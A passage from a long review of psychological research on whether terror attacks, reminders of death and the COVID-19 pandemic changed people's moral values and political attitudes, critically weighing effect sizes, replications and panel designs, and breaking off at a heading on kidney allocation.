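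Testing whether the left moved more than the right means comparing two changes, and the difference between them is harder to estimate than either change alone. Van de Vyver and colleagues tested this difference for six outcomes, with p-values of .007 for fairness, .013 for loyalty, .023 for prejudice against immigrants and .034 for prejudice against Muslims. Only fairness passes a strict correction for six tests, which requires a p-value below about .008. There is stronger evidence that loyalty and prejudice against immigrants rose on the left (both p < .001).

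The researchers argue that the changes in loyalty and fairness explained the rise in prejudice. When they controlled for loyalty and fairness, the difference between left and right in the rise in prejudice was no longer statistically significant. But the coefficient only shrank from −0.08 to −0.05 for Muslims and from −0.09 to −0.05 for immigrants, so more than half of the difference remained. The interviewers also asked about values and prejudice in the same conversation, so the data would look the same if the attack first made people hostile to immigrants and the hostility then made them less keen on equality for all groups.

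### Four predictions about danger and politics

Psychologists disagree about how danger changes people's politics, and their accounts also differ on who should change their moral values after an attack.

| Account | People on the left | People on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Danger makes everyone more conservative | Move right | Move right |
| Danger makes liberals think like conservatives | Move right | Hardly move |
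| Danger makes people defend what they already believe | Move left | Move right |
| The direction depends on the danger | Move toward the policies that address it | Move toward the policies that address it |

John Jost and colleagues argued in 2003 that conservatism appeals to people partly because it reduces fear and uncertainty. If so, an attack should push everyone to the right. Nail and McGregor (2009), in *Conservative Shift among Liberals and Conservatives Following 9/11/01*, found this pattern by comparing two separate groups of about 70 American adults, one surveyed in late 2000 and the other a month or two after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Participants rated eight political targets, such as feminists and military spending, from −5 to 5. Liberals in the later group were 0.8 points more conservative than liberals in the earlier group. The difference was 0.9 points for moderates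 and 1.2 for conservatives.

Nearly two-thirds of the total shift came from two targets, George W. Bush and military spending. Bush went from being a candidate in a disputed election in late 2000 to being the president of a country at war a year later. The other six targets all moved in the conservative direction, but none changed significantly. Someone whose values haven't changed could also sensibly want a stronger army after an attack.

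The London results fit the second account better, since only people on the left changed their views. Nail, McGregor and colleagues (2009), in *Threat causes liberals to think like conservatives*, reasoned that conservatives feel threatened most of the time, so a new threat changes little for them. They used a threat that had little to do with what they measured, to rule out the possibility that people were responding sensibly to a real enemy. They had 68 American students read about an Enron executive who either faced prosecution for fraud or would probably escape on a technicality. The students then rated two essays, one praising the United States and one criticizing it.

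Among students who read that the executive would be prosecuted, liberals barely favored the patriotic essay, while conservatives favored it by about 2.4 points on an 11-point scale. Liberals who read that he would escape favored it by 1.8 points. This is a large change for a news story to cause, and the study split only 68 people into groups by politics and article, so the true effect is probably much smaller.

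In another of the experiments, 58 Canadian students wrote about their own death or about watching television. The researchers counted students as psychologically liberal if they cared little about consistency. These students became more certain of their opinions on abortion and capital punishment after writing about death. Nail and colleagues treat certainty as a conservative trait, but a student who becomes more certain that abortion should be legal hasn't become more conservative in any ordinary sense. The third account also predicts the increase in certainty.

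The premise about conservatives is doubtful too. *Conservatives and liberals have similar physiological responses to threats*, a post by researchers who repeated a famous 2008 experiment, reports two conceptual replications and a closer, preregistered one. None found that conservatives' bodies react more strongly to threatening images. Conservatives could still worry more without having a stronger physical response, so these results weaken the premise without refuting it.

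The third account, from terror management theory, is that people cope with threats by holding more tightly to the beliefs they already have. Castano and colleagues (2011) reported this pattern, with liberals becoming more liberal and conservatives more conservative. If this pattern were common, opinions should spread out after an attack. But the political scores in Nail and McGregor's study had almost the same standard deviation before September 11 (1.82) and after it (1.91), and in London the gap between left and right narrowed.

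The fourth account explains why earlier experiments pointed in different directions. Eadeh and Chang (2020) had Americans read about dangers that left-wing policies seem better suited to address, such as pollution, corporate misconduct and losing access to health care. People then moved left on the issue they had read about. Corporate misconduct was also the threat in the Enron experiment, where it made liberals more patriotic. So the same kind of threat may move people left on business regulation and toward their own group on something else.

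Researchers count many different things as threats, and a finding about one may not apply to the rest. Crawford's (2017) review lists disgusting images, disorder, uncertainty, out-groups, thoughts of death and reminders of terrorism, among others.

The broadest test, *The Association Between Threat and Politics Depends on the Type of Threat* (Brandt, Turner-Zwinkels and colleagues, 2020), covers 60,378 people in 56 countries and territories. It tested 30 associations between six kinds of threat and five political beliefs. Six associations linked threat with right-wing beliefs, nine linked it with left-wing beliefs, and 15 were not significant. People who worried more about war and terrorism were more conservative about social issues and placed themselves further to the political right. People who had gone without food, medicine or income favored equal incomes more.

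The link also differed between countries. In the United States, the people most worried about violence placed themselves further right than the least worried, by 13% of the scale, while in Kazakhstan they placed themselves further left, by 10%. Anyone who studied only violence and only Americans, as many psychologists have, would conclude that threat makes people conservative. But Brandt and colleagues measured worry and politics at the same time, so the American result may only mean that conservatives worry more about terrorists. *The complicated but solvable threat-politics relationship (2022)* proposes that perceived threat and political views influence each other.

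### Imagining that nothing can hurt you

If danger makes people more conservative, safety should make them more liberal. Napier and colleagues (2018) tested this by asking people to imagine having a superpower. Conservatives who imagined being invulnerable to physical harm gave more liberal answers on social issues than those who imagined being able to fly. Their economic views did not change in the same way, and liberals' views hardly changed.

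This complements the idea of reactive liberals. If conservatives already feel threatened, a new danger should affect mostly liberals, and relief from danger should affect mostly conservatives. The experiments also compared two superpowers, so the pleasure of imagining one is less likely to explain the difference. However, invulnerable people would have less need for strict rules or strong borders, so participants may have answered as the invulnerable people they imagined being. *Priming Liberalism (2017)*, a blog post about Bargh's account of the research, points out that many similar experiments have failed to replicate. Like most research on threat, the experiments measured political attitudes, not how much people care about loyalty or fairness.

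### Terrorism and political attitudes in 326 studies

A single attack can easily be unusual, but *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes* (Godefroidt, 2022) covers 326 studies from 1985 to 2020, with more than 400,000 respondents. Its results are correlations, which the table also converts to d.

| Outcome | Average correlation | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|
| Hostility toward other groups | 0.126 | 0.25 |
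| Political conservatism | 0.131 | 0.26 |
| Support for the nation and its leaders | 0.090 | 0.18 |
| Hostility, only studies of exposure to specific acts of violence | 0.044 | 0.09 |
| Conservatism, only studies of exposure to specific acts of violence | 0.072 | 0.14 |

The first three rows mix different kinds of evidence. Many of the studies correlated people's reported fear of terrorism with their politics, which is weak evidence about cause. The last two rows address our question more directly, because their studies compared people before and after an attack or showed some people news of one. The effects in these rows are about half as large or less, and the effect on hostility is not significantly different from zero.

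Godefroidt calculates that an effect of the overall average size would lower a neutral person's feelings toward illegal immigrants by about 7 degrees on a thermometer from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). By the same method, an effect of the size estimated from specific acts of violence would lower them by only about 2 degrees.

Authoritarian attitudes (0.170) and support for security at the expense of civil liberties (0.164) had the strongest correlations with terrorism. Attitudes less connected to the danger, such as views on environmental policy, were in a leftover category with an average correlation of 0.004, which doesn't fit well with the idea that fear affects all judgments. The correlation with support for leaders depended heavily on September 11, averaging 0.224 in studies that referred to the attacks and 0.061 in the rest. *Do jihadist terrorist attacks cause changes in institutional trust?*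 (Naegel, Nivette and Czymara, 2024) similarly found that much of the European evidence that people rally behind institutions after attacks came from unusual cases, such as the Charlie Hebdo attack of 2015.

Godefroidt found little sign of publication bias, except in the studies of support for leaders. This literature therefore looks more reliable than the one on disgust, although only 11 of the studies were preregistered. Nearly all the studies concerned Western countries and Israel, and most concerned Islamist violence. In the few on other kinds of terrorism, the association with hostility was not significant. If violence by someone from the majority group has less effect, people may be reacting more to who carried out the attack than to the danger.

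None of these outcomes is a measure of moral foundations. Suppose a woman supports more government surveillance whenever

pS > L

where p is the chance that surveillance will prevent an attack, S is how much preventing one matters to her, and L is how much she minds losing privacy. If S is 10 and L is 2, she opposes surveillance when p is 0.1, because 0.1 × 10 is only 1. If a bombing convinces her that p is 0.3, the left side rises to 3 and she supports it. Her vote has changed, but S and L, which describe her values, are the same as before.

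Political change might still lead to moral change later. *Moral "foundations" as the product of motivated social cognition* cites longitudinal work by Hatemi and colleagues in which people's political ideology predicted their later moral intuitions much better than their intuitions predicted their later ideology. It also cites van Leeuwen and Park, who found that people who see the world as dangerous endorse the binding foundations more, but not care and fairness. The adaptation view predicts this pattern, but the finding is a correlation between people, and those who already value authority may see more danger.

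### Reminders of death

Researchers can randomly assign people to think about death, which they can't do with terror attacks. Such experiments test terror management theory, which Greenberg, Pyszczynski and Solomon developed in the 1980s. According to the theory, people manage their fear of death by believing in a culture that will outlast them, so reminding them that they will die should make them defend that culture's values and condemn people who violate them.

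In the best-known early experiment on moral judgment, Rosenblatt and colleagues (1989) asked 22 American municipal judges to set bail for a woman accused of prostitution. Judges who had first answered questions about their own death set an average bail of $455, compared with $50 for the others. *A set of failed replications of the mortality salience effects* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) describes the usual procedure in later experiments, in which people write about dying or about something neutral, do an unrelated task for a few minutes, and then rate essays for and against their country.

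Burke and colleagues (2010) pooled 277 experiments on reminders of death and found an average correlation of .35, or a d of about 0.75. If that were right, writing about death for a few minutes would affect people's judgments almost seven times as much as incidental disgust does, and about three times as much as the London bombings affected how much people on the left valued loyalty.

The 1994 finding is almost certainly wrong. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2019) repeated the experiment with 2,220 participants in 21 laboratories. According to the Center for Open Science's announcement of the study, the team wanted a finding that would probably replicate but might depend on experts' know-how. Some laboratories therefore used a procedure designed with advice from specialists in the theory, and others designed their own. Neither approach produced the effect.

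Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski objected that the team had not followed its registered plan, which required a minimum number of participants in each condition. The first analysis included laboratories that fell short. When the critics excluded those laboratories, they found a significant effect in the remaining ones that had used the experts' procedure. The complaint is fair, because registering a plan is meant to stop researchers from deciding whom to include after seeing the results. But the critics found the effect in only one subset of the laboratories, and the published version of the replication, which had stricter exclusions and 1,550 participants, still found no effect.

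In *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4*, Haaf, Hoogeveen and colleagues (2020) tested how much the exclusion rules mattered by repeating the analysis under many combinations of rules and statistical assumptions. Most combinations gave evidence against the effect, and the estimated d ranged from 0.03 to 0.18. Even if d were 0.18, an experiment would need about 480 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, far more than most of the original experiments had.

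A weak reminder doesn't easily explain the failure. Rife and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report Study 3 From Trafimow and Hughes 2012*, tested 3,447 people in 22 laboratories and confirmed that such tasks make thoughts of death come to mind more easily. But the effect was stronger right after the task than after a delay, the opposite of what terror management theorists had argued. Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 800 studies of death reminders, and Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) suggests that their review may put an end to the theory.

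These failures don't show that mortal danger has no effect on values, because writing about death in a quiet room is very different from surviving a bombing. But they do remove what looked like the best experimental evidence that the effect is large.

### How long the changes last

The London surveys took only one measurement after the attack, so they can't show whether the shift faded, or how quickly. A rise in loyalty of 0.24 standard deviations after one month could be permanent, or it could have started at 0.48 and halved every month, which would leave 0.03 after four months.

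The correlation between people's politics and their attitudes to immigrants was .19 before the bombings and .09 a month afterwards. Van de Vyver and colleagues also looked at another survey series, British Social Attitudes, in which the correlation was .19 later in 2005 and again in 2008. They take this to mean that the gap between left and right had reopened.

The 2008 figure is fairly reliable, with 2,072 respondents. The 2005 figure comes from only 289 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about .08 to .30, so the gap might not have changed since the month after the attack. The 2005 survey also began in August, at about the same time as the interviews after the bombings. A wider gap doesn't show that the left became less prejudiced again, because the right could have become more prejudiced. Neither follow-up concerned loyalty or fairness.

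Other studies also suggest that much of the effect fades. In Godefroidt's analysis, the association between terrorism and hostility was 0.143 when researchers measured both at the same time and 0.062 when at least a day separated the measurements. For conservatism, the drop from 0.137 to 0.084 was smaller and not quite statistically significant. Studies with a delay probably differ in other ways too, and only 22 of the 326 studies followed people over time.

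Bonanno and Jost (2006) studied people who had been close to the September 11 attacks, many of whom said they had become more conservative over the following 18 months. That could be a lasting effect of mortal danger, but the survivors were describing the change from memory. New attacks can also renew old reactions. Germann, Godefroidt and Mendez (2022), in *Islamist Terrorism Continues to Affect Political Attitudes*, used opinions that a website collected from thousands of British voters every day, and found that support for restrictive security measures rose after the London Bridge attacks of 2017 and 2019.

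### A panel that is already running

To find out whether an attack changes moral values, researchers need a panel, a group of people who answer the same questions repeatedly, that is already running when the attack happens. Comparing people with themselves removes lasting differences between them, and it also takes far fewer participants. If ρ is the correlation between a person's answers on two occasions, an 80% chance of detecting a change of d requires about

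n = 2(1 − ρ)(1.96 + 0.84)²/d²

people. With ρ = 0.7 and d = 0.1, that is about 470, compared with nearly 1,600 before and another 1,600 after if the researchers interview different people each time.

A panel can't by itself separate the effect of an attack from the effects of other news. If researchers interviewed a random subset of the panel every day, they could compare answers from the days just before and just after the attack, when little else had changed. A similar panel in a country that paid less attention to the attack would help them estimate its effect over the following months. Researchers can register their questions and analysis before an attack happens.

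The questions should separate values from beliefs and from feelings about particular groups. Panel members could complete a full moral foundations questionnaire and also judge someone who betrays a friend, a student who insults a teacher and the man who keeps the cash from a wallet. The survey should also ask how likely they think another attack is. If they condemned disloyalty between friends more strongly, and still did two years later, the bombing would have changed how much they value loyalty. If they only felt more loyal to their country and more suspicious of the attackers' group, it would have changed their attachments and fears but not necessarily their moral values.

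## Whether the COVID-19 pandemic changed moral values

The COVID-19 pandemic exposed nearly everyone to a dangerous infection and lasted for years, whereas a bitter drink disgusts people for a few minutes and a bombing directly threatens only the people near it. A few psychologists had happened to ask people about their values shortly before the pandemic began, so they could ask the same people again. The comparisons between countries with more and less disease did not follow the same people over time.

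The pandemic tests all three views. If feelings drive moral judgment, months of fear and disgust should have made people harsher about many kinds of acts, even unrelated ones such as keeping the cash from a found wallet. Supporters of the misattribution account could decline to make this prediction, because people in 2020 knew why they were anxious. If people judge by harm, intention and norms, they should have changed their minds about parties and handshakes but not about theft. If moral values adapt to disease, people should have come to value loyalty, authority and especially purity more, while their concern for care and fairness stayed about the same.

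### The same Americans before and after

Between September 2019 and February 2020, Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues, a Swedish research group, tested versions of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire on 332 Americans, who were paid participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. When the virus became a serious threat, the group invited them to answer again, and 237 did so between March 12 and May 10, 2020. As the group reports in *The Advent of the COVID-19 Epidemic Did Not Affect Americans’ Endorsement of Moral Foundations* (2021), they expected endorsement of the binding foundations to rise, particularly among liberals and among people who felt most threatened by the virus.

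The table shows the average changes, measured in standard deviations. Some versions of the questionnaire did not include the questions on care and fairness, so fewer people answered them.

| Foundation | Everyone | Liberals | People who felt more threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| Fairness | −0.04 | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Loyalty | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Authority | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
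| Purity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Number of people (binding / care and fairness) | 237 / 161 | 123 / 79 | 96 / 73 |

None of the three expectations was confirmed. Loyalty and authority scores rose a little among people who felt more threatened, but by only 0.05 and 0.04 among the 33 of them who had answered the full questionnaire. Purity scores, which should respond most to a disease, did not change.

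The null result came from 237 people, so the study could have missed a small change. By the formula for panels, and again assuming a correlation (ρ) of 0.7 between a person's two answers, it had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 0.14 standard deviations in the binding foundations and 0.17 in care and fairness. It was probably a bit more sensitive for purity. Vartanova and colleagues report that the upper end of the confidence interval for purity was a rise of about 0.1 points on the scale from 0 to 5, or 0.07 standard deviations, which implies that the study could have detected a change of about 0.1 standard deviations. Conservatives scored 1.07 points higher on purity than liberals, so even a rise of 0.1 points would be less than a tenth of that difference.

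After the London bombings, loyalty to Britain rose by about 0.24 standard deviations among people on the left. A change that large is unlikely among the 123 American liberals, because the interval for loyalty extends only to roughly 0.17 (again with ρ = 0.7). The study could easily have missed a change of 0.05, which would take about 1,900 people to detect reliably.

Timing is a more serious weakness than sample size. The 73 people who answered the full questionnaire did so first in September 2019, well before the outbreak, and again between March 12 and 15, 2020, when Americans had only just begun to take the virus seriously. Nearly all the others answered again in late April or May, but they had first answered in February, when some of them may already have been worried. Most of them answered only the relevance items, which are questions about what matters to people when they make moral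 judgments. Vartanova and colleagues suggest that people may answer such questions by recalling their past judgments, in which case a real change would show up late.

Other before-and-after studies they review found small changes in related attitudes. Right-wing authoritarianism, which combines obedience to authority with hostility to people who break conventions, rose by about 0.15 standard deviations in Poland and 0.05 in the United Kingdom. Endorsement of gender stereotypes rose by about 0.1 in the United States. A study of 237 people would often miss changes of this size. But in the British and American studies, the changes were weakly related or unrelated to how threatened people felt, so it isn't clear that fear of the disease caused them.

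### Visiting grandparents and sacrificing strangers

*Moral Decision-Making During COVID-19* (Francis and McNabb, 2022) also has data from before the pandemic. In August 2019, 107 people answered 14 dilemmas about killing one person to save several. In the best known, a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless you push a very large stranger into its path. Of the original participants, 83 answered again in April 2020, and 73 answered a third time that autumn.

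On average, participants chose to sacrifice the one person in 65% of the dilemmas before the pandemic, 64% in April and 68% in the autumn. These differences were not significant (p = .12), but the sample was too small to detect anything less than a medium-sized change.

*Reduced utilitarian willingness to violate personal rights during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Antoniou, Romero-Kornblum and colleagues, 2021) compared 125 older Americans who answered 24 moral dilemmas in 2014 with 133 others who answered them in 2020. The participants' average age was 76. The two groups chose the best total outcome about equally often overall, but the 2020 group chose it an average of 0.72 fewer times in the eight dilemmas where this meant violating someone's rights (p = .001). One of those dilemmas asks whether to give someone a deadly injection to identify the cure for an epidemic, which may have felt less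 hypothetical in 2020. The pandemic may not be the cause of the difference, because the groups were tested six years apart and only the 2014 group received a gift card for taking part.

Francis and McNabb found stronger signs of change in judgments of everyday acts. During the pandemic, they asked people how wrong it was to do 20 things, including breaking social distancing, neglecting hygiene and hoarding. They concluded that previously neutral acts, such as visiting your grandparents or arranging a house party, had become moral matters. They acknowledge that they have no ratings of these acts from before the pandemic. This is a problem for hoarding, which many people already disapproved of, but it matters less for visits to grandparents, which hardly anyone would have condemned in 2019.

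This is a change in the moral domain, and it seems connected to behavior. People who condemned these acts more strongly also reported following official guidelines more closely, both in April (r = .31) and in the autumn (r = .40), when none of the countries in the study was under a national lockdown.

### Which norms changed in 43 countries

If a dangerous disease makes people stricter in general, norms about funerals and theft should tighten along with norms about hygiene. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2024) tests this with 30,431 respondents in 43 countries. The researchers ran a survey between April and December 2019 and repeated it between March and July 2020, mostly with different people from the same kinds of groups. They expected all of the following measures to rise.

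| What respondents reported | Change (d) |
|---|---|
| In how many of six situations people should wash their hands | +0.32 |
| How strong social norms are in their country | −0.11 |
| How often they confront, avoid or gossip about people who behave badly | −0.07 |
| How strongly they disapprove of five specific violations | −0.04 |
| How appropriate it is to punish those violations | +0.03 |

Only views on hand washing clearly became stricter. On average, respondents thought people should wash their hands in 4.07 of six situations before the pandemic and 4.50 afterwards, and the average rose in 41 of the 42 countries with usable answers. The increase was largest for the situations most relevant to the virus, such as after shaking someone's hand. Disapproval of specific violations, such as stealing shared resources or listening to music on headphones at a funeral, did not change consistently.

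Norms weakened by only about 0.03 standard deviations after controlling for age, gender and student status, although the researchers had predicted they would strengthen. Many respondents were students in large cities, and norms may have changed for reasons unrelated to the pandemic. Still, a sample this size should have revealed any general tightening large enough to matter.

The paper offers several explanations for the lack of change. Culture may adapt too slowly for a few months of disease to affect it, or each threat may strengthen only the norms that help people deal with it. Under the first explanation, values could still adapt to disease, but only over years or generations. The second fits the view that people judge by harm and norms as well as it fits the view that values adapt to disease.

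### Worry and harsher judgments

Henderson and Schnall (2021), in *Disease and Disapproval*, reached a conclusion closer to the view that feelings drive judgment. In three studies between March and May 2020, 913 Americans rated 60 violations unrelated to the virus, such as first cousins marrying or a man leaving the family business to work for its main competitor.

People worried about catching COVID-19 made harsher moral judgments than people who weren't, by 0.47 standard deviations in the first study, 0.42 in the second and 0.24 in the third. They were harsher about all five moral foundations, and political differences did not explain the gap. Schnall comments in a University of Cambridge article on the research that there is "no rational reason to be more judgemental of others" because of worry about getting sick.

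These results don't show that worry caused the harshness. Some people may be more anxious, more conscientious or more inclined to give extreme answers, any of which could raise both ratings. In the first study, the researchers tried to raise worry by having a random half of the participants read a newspaper article on the dangers of the virus, while the other half read one about national parks. The article didn't make people more worried, perhaps because they had already seen so much news about the virus, so the experiment could not test the effect of worry. Worry was also no greater in Washington State, which had 904 cases at the time, than in Maine, which had 17.

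In the third study, the difference disappeared once Henderson and Schnall controlled for how easily contamination disgusts people (p = .94). They think the pandemic may have made people more sensitive to contamination, because average sensitivity was higher in May than in March. But the March participants came only from Washington and Maine, while the May participants were younger and came from the whole country, so the two groups may have differed in sensitivity from the start.

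In the first study, 65% of people were worried, and they judged 0.24 points more harshly than the rest. If worry caused that difference, and nobody had been worried about the virus a few months earlier, the pandemic would have raised the average rating by roughly 0.65 × 0.24, or 0.16 points, which is about 0.3 standard deviations. Vartanova and colleagues followed the same people over time and found no comparable change. They measured moral foundations rather than verdicts, so the comparison is imperfect, but a rise in harshness that extends to all five foundations should have been detectable in their data.

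The association is also broader than the adaptation view predicts, since that view expects a link mainly with the binding foundations. *The Moral Foundations of Desired Cultural Tightness* similarly reports that people who felt more threatened by the coronavirus scored higher on both the individualizing and the binding foundations.

### Disease as an excuse

A 2021 vignette study found that people can also become more lenient when a disease is involved. The researchers wrote moral violations in three versions, one set in the COVID-19 pandemic, one involving another health threat and one with no threat. The 396 participants, mostly in their early twenties, rated the violations as more acceptable the greater the threat of disease in the story.

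We would expect the opposite if disease simply amplified condemnation. The likely reason is that a threat can justify an act. Suppose a man skips his sister's wedding. With no explanation, he seems disloyal. But if he had a cough during an epidemic and stayed away to protect guests like his grandmother, most people would forgive him, and some would think he had done the right thing. They can excuse him without valuing loyalty any less, because protecting the guests was a good reason to stay away.

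The study doesn't refute the strict form of the amplification hypothesis, which concerns disgust from a source unrelated to the act being judged. In this study, the disease was part of the story and gave readers a relevant reason to judge differently. Reading about a threat also may not have made them more disgusted or afraid. But the study does show that researchers can't assume more disease pushes every verdict in the same direction.

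### When a handshake can infect

People's moral judgments could have changed during the pandemic for at least three reasons. People may have given different weight to their moral concerns, applied the same concerns to new facts about harm, or followed new rules from governments and health authorities.

Suppose a woman considers it wrong to shake hands whenever

pH + vR > K

Here p is the probability that a handshake passes on a dangerous infection, and H is how much she cares about preventing one. R is 1 if health authorities have told people not to shake hands and 0 otherwise, and v is how much she cares about following such rules. K is how much she values a friendly greeting. H, v and K describe her values, while p and R describe her circumstances as she understands them.

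Let H be 1,000, v be 2 and K be 1. In 2019, p is 0.0001 and there is no rule, so the left side is 0.1. She sees nothing wrong with a handshake and thinks a man who refuses her hand is rude. In the spring of 2020, she learns that p has risen to 0.01. The left side is now 10, so she thinks a handshake is wrong and a man who refuses one is considerate. Both judgments have reversed, although she cares about harm and courtesy as much as before.

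A rule could also lead her to condemn the handshake without any new danger. If no one in her town is infected, p stays at 0.0001, but a ban on handshakes raises the left side to 2.1. A change in her values could do the same. If p and R stay as they were in 2019 but H rises to 20,000, the left side is 2, and she condemns the handshake.

Since all three changes produce the same verdict on handshakes, researchers have to ask about other cases:

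- If she cares more about harm to people's health, she should also become stricter about drunk driving, which has nothing to do with the virus.
- If she has learned new facts, she should see no problem with a handshake between two people she knows to be immune.
- If she is following a rule, she should stop objecting when the authorities withdraw it, even if the danger remains.

If she cares more about purity, she might object even to a handshake that she knew was safe, such as one in clean gloves.

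The evidence mostly suggests that norms changed because people learned new facts. Hand-washing norms became stricter where the virus made washing more useful, while norms about funerals and theft hardly changed. Hand-washing norms also rose more in countries where people feared the virus more, but not detectably more where governments had stricter policies. This is only weak evidence against the influence of rules, because the estimate for government policy wasn't precise enough to rule out a modest effect. Rules and facts are also hard to separate, because a government that bans handshakes also tells people that handshakes are dangerous.

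Across five preregistered experiments with 2,944 American adults, perceived harm predicted people's condemnation of social-distancing breaches better than perceived impurity did. Perceived impurity still predicted some of the condemnation that perceived harm did not, so harm may not fully explain it.

Careful thinking, as well as fear, seems to have led people to condemn those who ignored COVID-19 guidelines. Kunnari, Francis and Sundvall (2024), in *The Changing Moral Environment*, studied the same people three times, starting before the pandemic. People who tended to deliberate about moral questions were more likely to condemn those who ignored the guidelines, even after the researchers controlled for fear of COVID-19.

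Bruchmann and LaPierre (2022), in *Moral Foundations Predict Perceptions of Moral Permissibility of COVID-19 Public Health Guideline Violations*, surveyed 118 American university students and found that those who endorsed the binding foundations more were more tolerant of people who broke the COVID-19 rules or refused vaccination. This is the opposite of what we would expect if respect for authority and purity had evolved to keep people safe in an epidemic. American politics may explain the result, since conservatives tend to score higher on these foundations and many of them opposed the rules. The sample was also small and included only students.

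### Order and security in Australia

The strongest evidence that values themselves changed comes from Australia. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Ella Daniel, Anat Bardi and colleagues describe a panel of more than 1,000 people who repeatedly rated how important various goals were in their lives. Victoria University of Wellington's *New research by Ron Fischer displays how core values changed* reports that the panel did this once a year from 2017 to 2019, then in April 2020 and again in November and December 2020.

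People's ratings of their values were stable until the pandemic. Then people rated security, order and tradition as more important, and still did at the end of 2020. Their ratings of caring for other people and nature held steady at first but had fallen by late 2020. Both changes were larger among people who worried about the virus.

The rise in order and tradition is close to what the adaptation view predicts for the binding foundations, and the three surveys before the pandemic make an older trend an unlikely explanation. The view does not predict the fall in caring for others. Australia had few infections in 2020, so lockdowns and isolation may have mattered more than the disease.

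The panel measured personal goals, though, which are not the same as moral judgments. A thirsty person ranks water higher than usual without changing her mind about what makes a good life. Australians who felt unsafe may have ranked safety higher in the same way. Showing that their moral values had changed would also require evidence that they condemned disobedience or disloyalty more, which the panel did not measure.

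### Did the changes last?

Surveys from other countries had mixed results. In Poland, Bojanowska and colleagues found that people rated security as more important two weeks into the first lockdown. According to *Changes in value priorities due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of German students, this rise had faded after four weeks, though following rules was still more important to people than before. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* reports no average change in values over 100 days of the pandemic, and *Pandemic and value change* found that security was as important to 995 Austrians in the spring of 2021 as it had been in May 2020. Neither study had surveyed people before the pandemic, so both would have missed a rise in its first weeks, even one that lasted.

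*Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese* (2025) compares values in 2018 and 2022. Tradition, security and conformity were about as important in 2022 as in 2018. Caring for others and concern for people and nature in general had become slightly less important, as they had in Australia. Either the pandemic never raised concern for order in Senegal, or the rise had disappeared by 2022. We can't tell which from this comparison, and other events in those four years could also have affected people's values.

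The most recent American evidence is about beliefs rather than values. In *Changes in Dangerous and Competitive Worldviews During the Coronavirus Epidemic*, Syropoulos, Mah and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,600 people in April 2020 and again in August 2021. People saw the world as more dangerous in the second survey, and the change was larger among conservatives, white Americans and older people. The pandemic is only one possible cause, since the same period included the murder of George Floyd, a disputed presidential election and the attack on the Capitol. In the handshake example, a belief like this is closer to p than to H. It could still affect values over time, because people who see the world as dangerous tend to endorse the binding foundations more, but the study did not measure that effect.

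The pandemic evidence rejects a large, quick rise in concern for purity among Americans, and it makes a general tightening of social norms in the first months very unlikely. It is much less informative about changes as small as 0.05 standard deviations, about people who nearly died or lost relatives, and about children who grew up during the lockdowns. A slow change in moral foundations also remains possible, because none of these studies measured the foundations in the same people before the pandemic and again several years later, when the danger had passed but any lasting change would remain.

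## How much moral judgments vary from one occasion to the next

People often answer the same moral question differently a week later, even when nobody has tried to influence them. This response instability gives a baseline for judging the effects of disgust and danger. If the woman who went from 5 to 6 in the smelly room would often move by a point in a clean room too, the change is weak evidence that the smell affected her judgment.

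A control group only partly solves this problem. People's answers waver about as much in a clean room as in a foul one, so the wavering doesn't bias the comparison between the two averages. But we can't tell from that comparison whether a change in one person's answer is more than ordinary wavering. We also can't tell whether the pooled estimate for incidental disgust, 0.11 standard deviations, is large or small compared with the changes that happen anyway.

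### The same dilemmas a week later

*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) reports a project with the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong in which participants judged six sacrificial dilemmas (cases like the runaway trolley) three times, six to eight days apart. In one dilemma, a surgeon could kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five people. In another, a man on a pier could make a noise that would draw a shark away from five swimmers and toward one. Participants rated each act from 1 (definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not). The researchers changed the characters' names to make participants less likely to remember their earlier answers.

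Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compared the first two rounds for 288 people, most of them British. About 49% of the ratings changed, by nearly two points on average. In 14% of cases, the person crossed the midpoint of the scale, for example from thinking that the surgeon should not kill the patient to thinking that he should. The share who crossed it ranged from 8% to 20%, depending on the dilemma.

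These reversals were spread widely among participants rather than concentrated in a few careless ones. If everyone had the same 14% chance of reversing on each dilemma, about 40% (0.86⁶) would have reversed on none of the six, which is close to the actual share of 46%.

The correlation between people's ratings in the two rounds was 0.66. Ratings of items on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire were about as unstable as ratings of dilemmas, though Rehren had expected dilemmas to be less stable than other moral questions because they are hard by design. Graham and colleagues retested people's scores on whole foundations and found correlations from 0.68 for fairness to 0.82 for purity. Curry and colleagues later found lower correlations, from 0.46 to 0.75, again with purity the most stable. A correlation of 0.7 is therefore a reasonable, though perhaps slightly high, assumption for working out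 how small a change a panel can detect.

A correlation also tells us how far individual answers move. If ratings have the same standard deviation s on both occasions and correlate at ρ, the change in a person's rating has a standard deviation of

s√(2(1 − ρ))

With ρ = 0.66, this is 0.82s, more than seven times the pooled effect of disgust. If s is 1.5 points, it comes to about 1.2 points, so the woman's move from 5 to 6 is well within the ordinary range.

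Some people may have changed their ratings for good reasons, after thinking about the surgeon during the week or discussing him with a friend. But a reasoned change should usually last, and people who changed a rating between the first and second rounds had about three times the odds of changing it again by the third. People who scored high on open-minded thinking did not change their ratings more often. Those who said they had changed their minds after reflection or discussion accounted for only about a sixth of the changed ratings.

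Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong caution that measurement error may explain much of the instability. Someone who is sure that the surgeon should not kill the patient may mark 6 one week and 7 the next, because the scale doesn't define the difference between them. People may also read a far-fetched story less carefully than they would consider a real decision. The unclear scale doesn't explain reversals well, since they averaged 3.6 points, but careless reading could produce some of them.

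### Choosing who gets a kidney

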